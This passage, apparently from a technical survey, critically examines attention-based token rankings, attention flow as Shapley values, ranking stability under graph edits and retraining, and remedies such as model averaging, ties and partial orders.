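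In the three-token example, the last column gives π₃ = 0.5π₃, so π₃ = 0. The middle column gives π₂ = 0.5π₂ + 0.3π₃, so π₂ = 0 and π = (1, 0, 0). The first token gets the entire score in any head with a causal mask, because softmax makes every permitted weight positive, so the walk eventually reaches the first token and can never leave. Mixing in the identity matrix slows the walk but doesn't change this result. A second version of TokenRank, for outgoing attention, moves from each token to those that attend to it, so with a causal mask the last token gets the entire score.

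For tables without a unique stationary vector, Erel and colleagues propose PageRank's remedy of occasionally restarting the walk at a random token. With a damping factor of 0.85 and uniform restarts, the scores become about (0.79, 0.13, 0.09). They now depend on the attention weights, but evenly spread attention would give (0.81, 0.12, 0.07), so most of the score still comes from the mask.

The order of the first and last tokens is in fact fixed in advance. With n tokens, the last one receives only restarts and its own attention, so

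πₙ = (0.15/n) / (1 − 0.85αₙₙ) ≤ 1/n.

The walk leaves the first token only by restarting, so π₁ is at least (0.15/n)/0.15 = 1/n. The last token cannot outrank the first, whatever the text.

Damped TokenRank inherits rank monotonicity from PageRank. If the raw score behind one attention weight rises, softmax shrinks the other weights in that row by the same factor, much as a new link on a web page dilutes the old ones. No token ranked below the one that gains attention can overtake it. A score can therefore satisfy a sensible axiom about graphs and still rank a token with a zero value vector first.

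The problem with masks doesn't arise in the published experiments because they all use image models, in which every patch can attend to every other. In the main test of the ranking, Erel and colleagues hid the top-ranked tokens of 5,000 ImageNet pictures from the first half of each classifier's layers, a few more at a time, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, relative to the original accuracy. Lower numbers mean the ranking found important tokens sooner.

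| Models | Random order | Attention from the central patch | Attention received | TokenRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| DINOv1 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best every time, but by a clear margin only for DINOv2. The test left out the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole picture, because hiding it immediately ruined accuracy. CLS ranked first in almost every head, so in those heads the experiment tested only the tokens ranked below it.

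In a second experiment, simple classifiers learned to recognise pictures from the attention scores alone. They were more accurate with TokenRank than with attention received, at 77.5% against 75.5% for DINOv1, 93.3% against 91.3% for DINOv2, and 76.1% against 75.8% for CLIP. In a third experiment, TokenRank replaced attention received in a method that guides an image generator. The distance between generated and real pictures fell from 52.5 to 50.1, but it was 45.8 without any guidance. These gains are modest and are not evidence about language models with causal masks.

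### Attention flow and its game

Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from the input tokens to the output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that these flows are the Shapley values of a game whose players are tokens in the same layer. An algorithm finds the maximum flow through the whole graph once, and the value v(S) of a set of tokens S is the part of that flow that passes through its members. Adding a token to any set then raises the value by the token's own flow, so its average contribution, which is its Shapley value, equals that flow.

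The result is correct for this game, but it is nearly trivial, because any list of numbers is the Shapley value of the game in which a set is worth the sum of its members' numbers. For example, if we gave three tokens random scores of 7, 1 and 2 and set v(S) to the sum of the scores in S, the scores would satisfy all of Shapley's axioms.

The same observation refutes another claim in the paper, that no game has raw attention weights as its Shapley values unless all tokens receive equal attention. The weights are the Shapley values of the artificial game in which a set's value is the sum of its tokens' weights. The proof works only for a more natural game, in which a set's value is the total attention its tokens give one another, with the attention to absent tokens redistributed. Each token's outgoing weights add up to 1, so each token adds exactly 1 to the value of any set it joins. In the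 three-token example, the Shapley values of this game are therefore (1, 1, 1), while attention received is (1.7, 0.8, 0.5).

Calculating the flow only once also causes problems. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two tokens each feed the same later node through an edge of capacity 0.5, but the node can pass on only 0.5 in total.

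| Method | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum flow for the whole graph | anything from 0 to 0.5 | the rest of 0.5 |
| A separate maximum flow for each token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, with the flow recalculated for each set | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the algorithm may send all the flow through one token, which violates symmetry in the game with recalculated flows. Metzger and colleagues use the second method. Its scores add up to 1, although only 0.5 can get through. They are Shapley values only of the game in which a group of tokens is worth the sum of their scores, a correspondence the paper calls trivial.

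All these games divide up attention without using the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct. They suggest that it reflects the model's confidence, but don't test this.

An example from Metzger and colleagues shows that the flow may reveal little about the output. A sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer." a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji cut this to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely label, with a probability of 0.59. Yet "killer" still had the highest flow among the ordinary tokens, and the emoji's flow was low.

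Attention flow also gives the first token the highest score in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, whatever the input. This happened even after Metzger and colleagues adjusted flow for causal models so that equal attention weights would give every position the same score. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from very short Reddit comments, but attention sinks are a more likely explanation. Gu and colleagues found them in 77% of the heads of GPT2-XL.

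### After the 2019 dispute

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. They found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. The second finding is close to a violation of implementation invariance, and the head with identical value vectors shows how it can arise. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that the weights could still be useful.

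Later research has been more specific about what the weights leave out. Cunningham and Cirone score token j by its share of the attention output o, counting only the part of its value vector that points in the output's direction:

cⱼ = αⱼ (o · vⱼ) / ‖o‖²

These shares add up to 1, and a token's share is negative if its contribution opposes the output. In the earlier example with values of 0, 2 and 4, the shares are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the sink drops from first place to last. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 45% of the variation in these shares for tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token.

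They then tested four ways of ranking tokens in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each ranking, they set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity. Raw attention predicted the effects worst. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector helped, and taking direction into account helped most.

The test somewhat favours the new score, because it removes a token by zeroing its value vector, which is also how the score defines a token's absence. The main comparison also excluded attention sinks from the tokens it removed. The shares add up to the output of one attention layer, so they satisfy completeness for that layer but not for the model's answer.

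## Whether a ranking must survive retraining and small edits

The axioms so far mostly apply to a score for one input to one trained network. But applicants update their details, researchers edit their graphs and banks retrain their models, and any of these changes can reorder the features. Some reordering is reasonable, since if an applicant's debts double, they should probably move up her list of reasons for refusal. A list that changes because the bank's training software drew different random numbers is harder to defend.

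### Small changes to a graph

In *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability* (2001), Ng, Zheng and Jordan ranked machine-learning papers by the citations among them. In each of five trials, they deleted a random 30% of the papers and ranked the rest again. Under PageRank, no paper in the original top ten moved by more than three places. Under HITS, the paper originally in fifth place fell to 171st, 119th and 99th in three of the trials.

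They also proved a limit on how far PageRank can move. Let ε be the probability that the random walk restarts at a random page, which is 1 minus the decay factor. If somebody changes the outgoing links of some pages, then

total change in all scores ≤ 2 · (total PageRank of the changed pages) / ε.

With the usual decay factor of 0.85, ε is 0.15. If the changed pages held 0.1% of the total score, the changes in all the pages' scores add up to at most 0.013, where the scores themselves sum to 1.

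To prove this, Ng and colleagues imagine one person browsing the old version of the web and another browsing the new one. They start on the same page, and whenever they restart, they jump to the same random page. They can separate only at a changed page, and they reunite at the next restart, which comes after 1/ε steps on average. They therefore spend at most a small fraction of their time apart, which limits the difference between the two sets of scores.

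Without damping, ε is 0 and the bound becomes infinite. The scores can in fact be this sensitive to small edits. Suppose page A keeps 99% of its score at each step and sends 1% to page B, and B does the same for A. (Each page could stand for a tightly knit group of pages.) Both score 1/2. If A stops sending its 1%, the undamped scores become 1 and 0, because all of B's score eventually moves to A. With a decay factor of 0.85, the scores change only to about 0.53 and 0.47.

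The influence score for attribution graphs has no damping either, but those graphs have no loops, so a similar argument works. Two backward walks stay together until they reach a node whose incoming edges have changed, so no node's influence can change by more than the total influence of the changed nodes. This limit applies to each node separately, so the sum of the changes across nodes can exceed it in a deep graph. The limit also allows large changes when an influential node is edited, as in the pruning example, where removing one node reversed the order of the other two.

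HITS has no restarts, and its stability depends on the eigengap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix it uses. In an example from Ng and colleagues, 100 pages link to one politician's website and 103 link to a rival's. The eigengap is only 3, and HITS gives the rival's site the whole score. If five new pages link to both sites, the scores change from 0 and 1 to about 0.60 and 0.80, but the order stays the same. Four new pages linking only to the first site would instead give that site the whole score.

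### Which centralities are stable

Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, keep the edges of a graph fixed and change only their weights. They call a centrality measure stable if every graph has a constant K such that no node's score changes by more than K times the total change in the weights.

| Measure | Constant K for a graph with n nodes |
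|---|---|
| Degree | 1 |
| Closeness, measured as total distance | n |
| Eigenvector centrality | 4 / eigengap |
| Betweenness | none |

Betweenness fails because it counts only the shortest paths, even when other paths are barely longer. In one counterexample, two groups of three nodes are connected by equally long routes through either of two middle nodes, each with a betweenness of 9. If one middle node's edges become longer by any amount, however small, all the shortest paths go through the other, and the scores become 0 and 18. Lengthening the other node's edges by slightly more would reverse the order.

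Segarra and Ribeiro propose replacing a node's betweenness with the total increase in the distances between other nodes when that node is removed. This measure is stable, with K = 2n². If two nodes provide almost equally short routes between the same other nodes, removing either one barely increases those distances, so both score close to zero.

Calling eigenvector centrality "stable" can be misleading, because K depends on the graph. With an eigengap of 0.01, K is 400. The scores never exceed 1, so the bound is useless once the weights have changed by more than 0.0025 in total. HITS has the same weakness, but Ng and colleagues present it as a reason for caution.

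Even when K is small, two nodes are certain to keep their order only if their scores differ by more than 2K times the total change in the weights. When Segarra and Ribeiro changed every weight in random 100-node networks by up to 1%, the node that moved furthest in the degree ranking moved 1.8 places on average.

With many nodes, small changes in the scores can reorder much of the ranking. Suppose 500 nodes each score 0.00101 and another 500 each score 0.00099. If the two groups exchange scores, the scores change by a total of only 0.02, but 250,000 of the 499,500 pairs reverse.

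Lempel and Moran (2004), in *Rank-Stability and Rank-Similarity of Link-Based Web Ranking Algorithms in Authority-Connected Graphs*, define stability for ranks separately from stability for scores. An algorithm is rank-stable if, even in the worst case, the share of page pairs whose order reverses after a fixed number of link changes approaches zero as the graph grows. PageRank's scores are stable, but Lempel and Moran prove that it is not rank-stable, even on graphs where chains of shared citations connect all the pages that receive links.

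On those graphs, SALSA passes because its scores are proportional to the number of incoming links. Changing k links changes the scores of at most k pages, so at most kN of the roughly N²/2 pairs can reverse, and that share shrinks towards zero as N grows. PageRank's rank monotonicity does not guarantee this, because it only prevents the page that receives a new link from falling in the ranking, and the order of the other pages can still change.

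### Small changes to the input

Lipschitz stability requires that the attributions change by at most a constant L times the distance the input moves. Integrated Gradients violates it in the bakery example, where flour's score suddenly drops to 0. Baseline Shapley satisfies it there because each ingredient's score is always half the number of cakes. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, satisfies it in general.

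Lipschitz stability keeps two features in order as long as their scores differ by more than 2L times the distance the input moves. We can't require much more than that, because a total ranking that depends on the input must change somewhere, however small the moves. If small enough moves never changed it, we could go from any applicant to any other in small steps, and everyone would get the same ranking.

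Requiring attributions to be stable under small edits can conflict with using them to decide what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a user can get what she wants by changing her input by at most some distance δ, the attributions point in a direction that gets it. They call a method robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, which is a weaker requirement than Lipschitz stability. They prove that for any δ and a wide range of user goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

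A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. A website accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let x be how much brighter the person is than the background, and suppose the website requires x² ≥ 1 and the user can change x by at most 1. At x = 0.1, she has to make the person brighter, since the other way would take a change of 1.1. At x = −0.1, she has to make the person darker. An attribution whose sign shows her which way to change x must be positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1. If it changes continuously, it is zero somewhere in between. A zero doesn't show her which way to change x, even though she could get her picture accepted from any point in between.

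Linear models avoid this conflict, and Fokkema and colleagues give conditions under which some other models do too. The conflict would also disappear in this example if the user could change x by only 0.5, because no allowed change would then get the desired result for pictures near x = 0, and their attributions could be anything. In models where the conflict remains, no method can be continuous and also always point the right way. SmoothGrad is continuous, so it sometimes points the wrong way. Counterfactual explanations, which find the nearest input that gets the desired result, always point the right way but jump at x = 0.

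Fokkema and colleagues discuss one solution, returning a set of attributions. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least one feature at 1 or above, and applicants can raise a single feature by up to 0.6. Someone at (0.7, 0.3) has to raise the first feature, someone at (0.3, 0.7) has to raise the second, and someone at (0.5, 0.5) can raise either. A total ranking has to switch abruptly somewhere between the first two applicants, while a list of options can include both features for the third, which is also more informative.

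### Retraining the model

Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 equally often and always have the same value in the training data. One training run might produce the model f = x₁ and another f = x₂. The two models agree on every training example, but under the marginal convention their Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2).

Taimeskhanov and Garreau require an attribution method to give nearly equal attributions to models whose outputs are nearly equal on all possible inputs. This continuity condition doesn't apply to these two models, because they disagree completely at (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. Retraining keeps a model's behaviour similar mainly on inputs that resemble the data, so continuity doesn't guarantee that the ranking survives retraining.

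Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- It is stable if it is one fixed ranking that applies to every model.
- It is total if it decides every pair. (The paper calls this "complete", but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

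The theorem assumes that for some pair of correlated features j and k, one model gives j the larger attribution and another gives k the larger. This is called the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. A total ranking must put one feature first, say j. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the second model, but faithfulness to that model requires k first. So no ranking can be total, stable and faithful. The proof was also checked by computer in the language Lean.

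The contradiction doesn't depend on totality, although the paper summarises the result as "pick two". Faithfulness requires j above k for the first model and k above j for the second, so no fixed ranking can satisfy both. A tie doesn't help, because it is unfaithful to both models under this definition. Totality matters only if we relax faithfulness so that a ranking may leave a pair undecided but must never contradict a model. A total ranking still fails this weaker test, but one that allows ties can pass it. This version of the theorem seems more useful, and the paper's remedies rely on it.

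The theorem's definition of "stable" is also very strict. In the credit-card default study described earlier, the same variable came first in 96 of 100 models. Most people would call that stable, but a fixed ranking would still be unfaithful to the other four models. The theorem applies equally to a 96–4 split and a 50–50 split, but for someone deciding whether to trust a ranking, the size of the minority matters more than whether there is one.

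Caraker and colleagues show when an even split should occur. Suppose that swapping two features, j and k, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that the training procedure treats them identically. For every model that ranks j above k, there is an equally accurate and equally likely model that ranks k above j, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. Real features are rarely this symmetric. If the average gap between their attributions is Δ and the standard deviation of that gap across models is σ, the share of models that reverse the usual order is roughly Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 44% when Δ/σ is 0.15 and 2% when it is 2.

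The conditional convention for absent features narrows the gap but usually doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier example where the features agreed 90% of the time, the model x₁ had conditional Shapley values of (0.3, 0.2) and the model x₂ would have (0.2, 0.3), so the order still reverses. Both models give a tie only when the features always agree. Caraker and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for features with equal effects. Their experiment is less useful because its program only approximates the conditional convention.

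### How often retraining changes the order

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees) with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of examples, then looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. A pair's flip rate is the share of models that order the two features differently from the majority. They counted a dataset as unstable if any correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%, and 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable.

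The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but not that most pairs are unstable. It counted every dataset with at least one unstable pair, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs is more likely to have one. This helps explain why 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were counted, compared with 93% of larger ones.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just over 10%. But chance can also push a steadier pair over the threshold. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses it 7.5% of the time, so with 20 such pairs there is a 79% chance that at least one crosses, assuming the pairs are independent.

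The most detailed results come from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. Across 50 XGBoost models, the ranking of two tumour cell measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a flip rate of 48%. The two have a correlation of 0.98. The paper sometimes defines the flip rate as the share of models in the minority and sometimes as the share of model pairs that disagree. A rate of 48% means the models split 24 to 26 under the first definition and 19 to 31 under the second, so under either one a single model is a poor guide to which measurement matters more.

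Correlation alone is not enough to cause this. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In real loan data from Lending Club, all three pairs of correlated features kept their order for the same reason.

The comparison between kinds of model needs more caution.

| Models of the breast cancer data | Share of pairs with a flip rate above 10% |
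|---|---|
| 20 neural networks, KernelSHAP | 87% |
| 50 XGBoost models, TreeSHAP, test set varies with the seed | 37% |
| 50 XGBoost models, TreeSHAP, same training data and test set | 23% |
| One neural network, KernelSHAP repeated 20 times | 11% |

In the main experiments, each seed also changed which examples were in the training and test sets. When the data stayed the same, the number of unstable XGBoost pairs fell from 162 to 102, so part of the 37% came from computing the attributions on different patients. The neural networks also used a different attribution program, which adds noise. The last row shows that this noise is too small to explain the 87%, but the gap between 87% and 37% still doesn't isolate the effect of using a neural network.

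Retraining on the same data changes a ranking only if training involves randomness. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns and kept the data fixed, all 50 models produced identical rankings. A bank could make its ranking reproducible this way, but new data could still change it.

The consequences for individuals can be large. One simulation of 10,000 loan applications used features that included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43% would have been given a different main reason for the refusal by at least one of 25 equally legitimate models.

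### Rankings of tokens after retraining

Caraker and colleagues also ranked the tokens in ten sentences by the average attention they received in DistilBERT, a small language model. The sentences had 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens. When they fine-tuned the model on film reviews with five different seeds, 14.5% of the pairs had a flip rate above 10%. When they instead added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies of the model, 88% did.

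The 88% is weak evidence about retraining. The noise was about 20 times as large as the changes from fine-tuning. Disagreement between models is interesting when the models work equally well, and adding noise does not ensure that they do. The 14.5% comes from a more realistic test, but with five models, one that disagrees with the other four is enough to push a pair over the threshold. The authors call the attention results suggestive and do not claim that their theorem covers them. Attention received is also a doubtful measure of importance, so a steadier ranking would not necessarily have been better.

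### Averaging over many models

Collecting more answers from the same model reduces sampling noise of the kind in llmSHAP, but it does not reduce disagreement between training runs, because each model's attributions may be exactly right for that model. Caraker and colleagues confirmed this by showing that resampling the data used to explain a single model did not change the flip rate. Their remedy, DASH, trains M models and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across them.

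Averaging over M models divides the variance by M, so the predicted flip rate falls to Φ(−Δ√M/σ). On synthetic data with correlated features, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging helped less for the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, where Δ/σ is about 0.15.

| Models averaged | Measured flip rate | Rate predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 44% |
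| 5 | 43.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 32% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 23% |
| 50 | 0% | 14% |

Averaging ten models did not lower the flip rate, and averaging 25 still left it at 30%. The rate was zero with 50 models, almost certainly because only 50 models existed, though the paper presents this as the point where the order is resolved. If each average used distinct models, every average of 50 was the same and the order could not flip. If models could repeat, the paper's formula predicts a flip rate of about 14%, so a measured rate of exactly zero would be very surprising. By the same formula, lowering the flip rate to 5% requires about 120 models.

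If two features are perfectly symmetric, Δ is 0 and the predicted flip rate is 50% for every M, so averaging over more models does not stabilize their order. The two averages get closer together, but one is still slightly larger by chance. Caraker and colleagues prove that the averages tie exactly when each feature dominates in the same number of models, which rarely happens in a random set of models. In practice, somebody has to choose how close two averages must be to count as a tie.

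An averaged ranking also describes what models trained this way tend to use, which may not be what the particular model that refused an applicant used. If that model relies on income and ignores debt, a ranking that averages it with 24 others may lead her to pay down her debts, which would not change the model's decision.

The bank could avoid this mismatch by basing its decisions on the average of the 25 models' predictions. Shapley values are additive, so the average of the models' signed Shapley values would then equal the Shapley value of the model in use. This doesn't work for the absolute values that DASH averages, because opposite contributions cancel in the averaged prediction but not in the ranking.

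### Ties, partial orders and group scores

The simplest way to report an unstable pair is as a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest dividing the average difference between two features by its standard error and calling the pair undecided if the result is below 1.96. A related method leaves features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. Its flip rates on the synthetic data were between 0.2% and 3.1%, partly because it left out the hard pairs. It ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs, while DASH ranked all of them.

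Ties have a logical problem, which three models are enough to show:

- Model 1 ranks debts first, income second and savings third.
- Model 2 ranks income first, debts second and savings third.
- Model 3 ranks debts first, savings second and income third.

All three models rank debts above savings, but they differ on the order of income and debts and on the order of income and savings. If we call both of those pairs ties, then debts and savings should also be tied, which contradicts the order that all three models give.

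A partial order avoids this by leaving pairs undecided without calling them equal. Here it would only rank debts above savings. Caraker and colleagues credit Gabriel Laberge and coauthors with observing in 2023 that rankings across a set of good models are naturally partial. An order that includes only the comparisons on which all the models agree is always consistent, because if every model ranks j above k and k above l, every model ranks j above l. It also never contradicts any of the models, so it satisfies the relaxed version of faithfulness.

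Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of models grows, since a single odd model can remove a comparison. Requiring 90% agreement is more practical, but it no longer guarantees consistency. If 90% of models rank j above k and 90% rank k above l, we can be sure only that 80% rank j above l, so that comparison might be missing from the list.

Another option is to score correlated features as a group. The models x₁ and x₂ give the 1/2 to different features, but the pair's total is 1/2 in both. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total with a warning that the order within the group is unreliable. A lender could then tell an applicant that income and debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main reason for refusal, and this would probably still be true after retraining.

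The totals should use signed attributions, because adding absolute values would give a group of +3 and −3 a score of 6 even though its members cancel out. The groups also depend on a chosen cut-off. The paper's, a correlation of 0.5, is a convention, and a different one could merge or split groups and so change their order. The applicant can't learn from a group score which member of the group to change. If the bank's current model uses only her income, she needs to know that, even if next month's model will use her debts instead.
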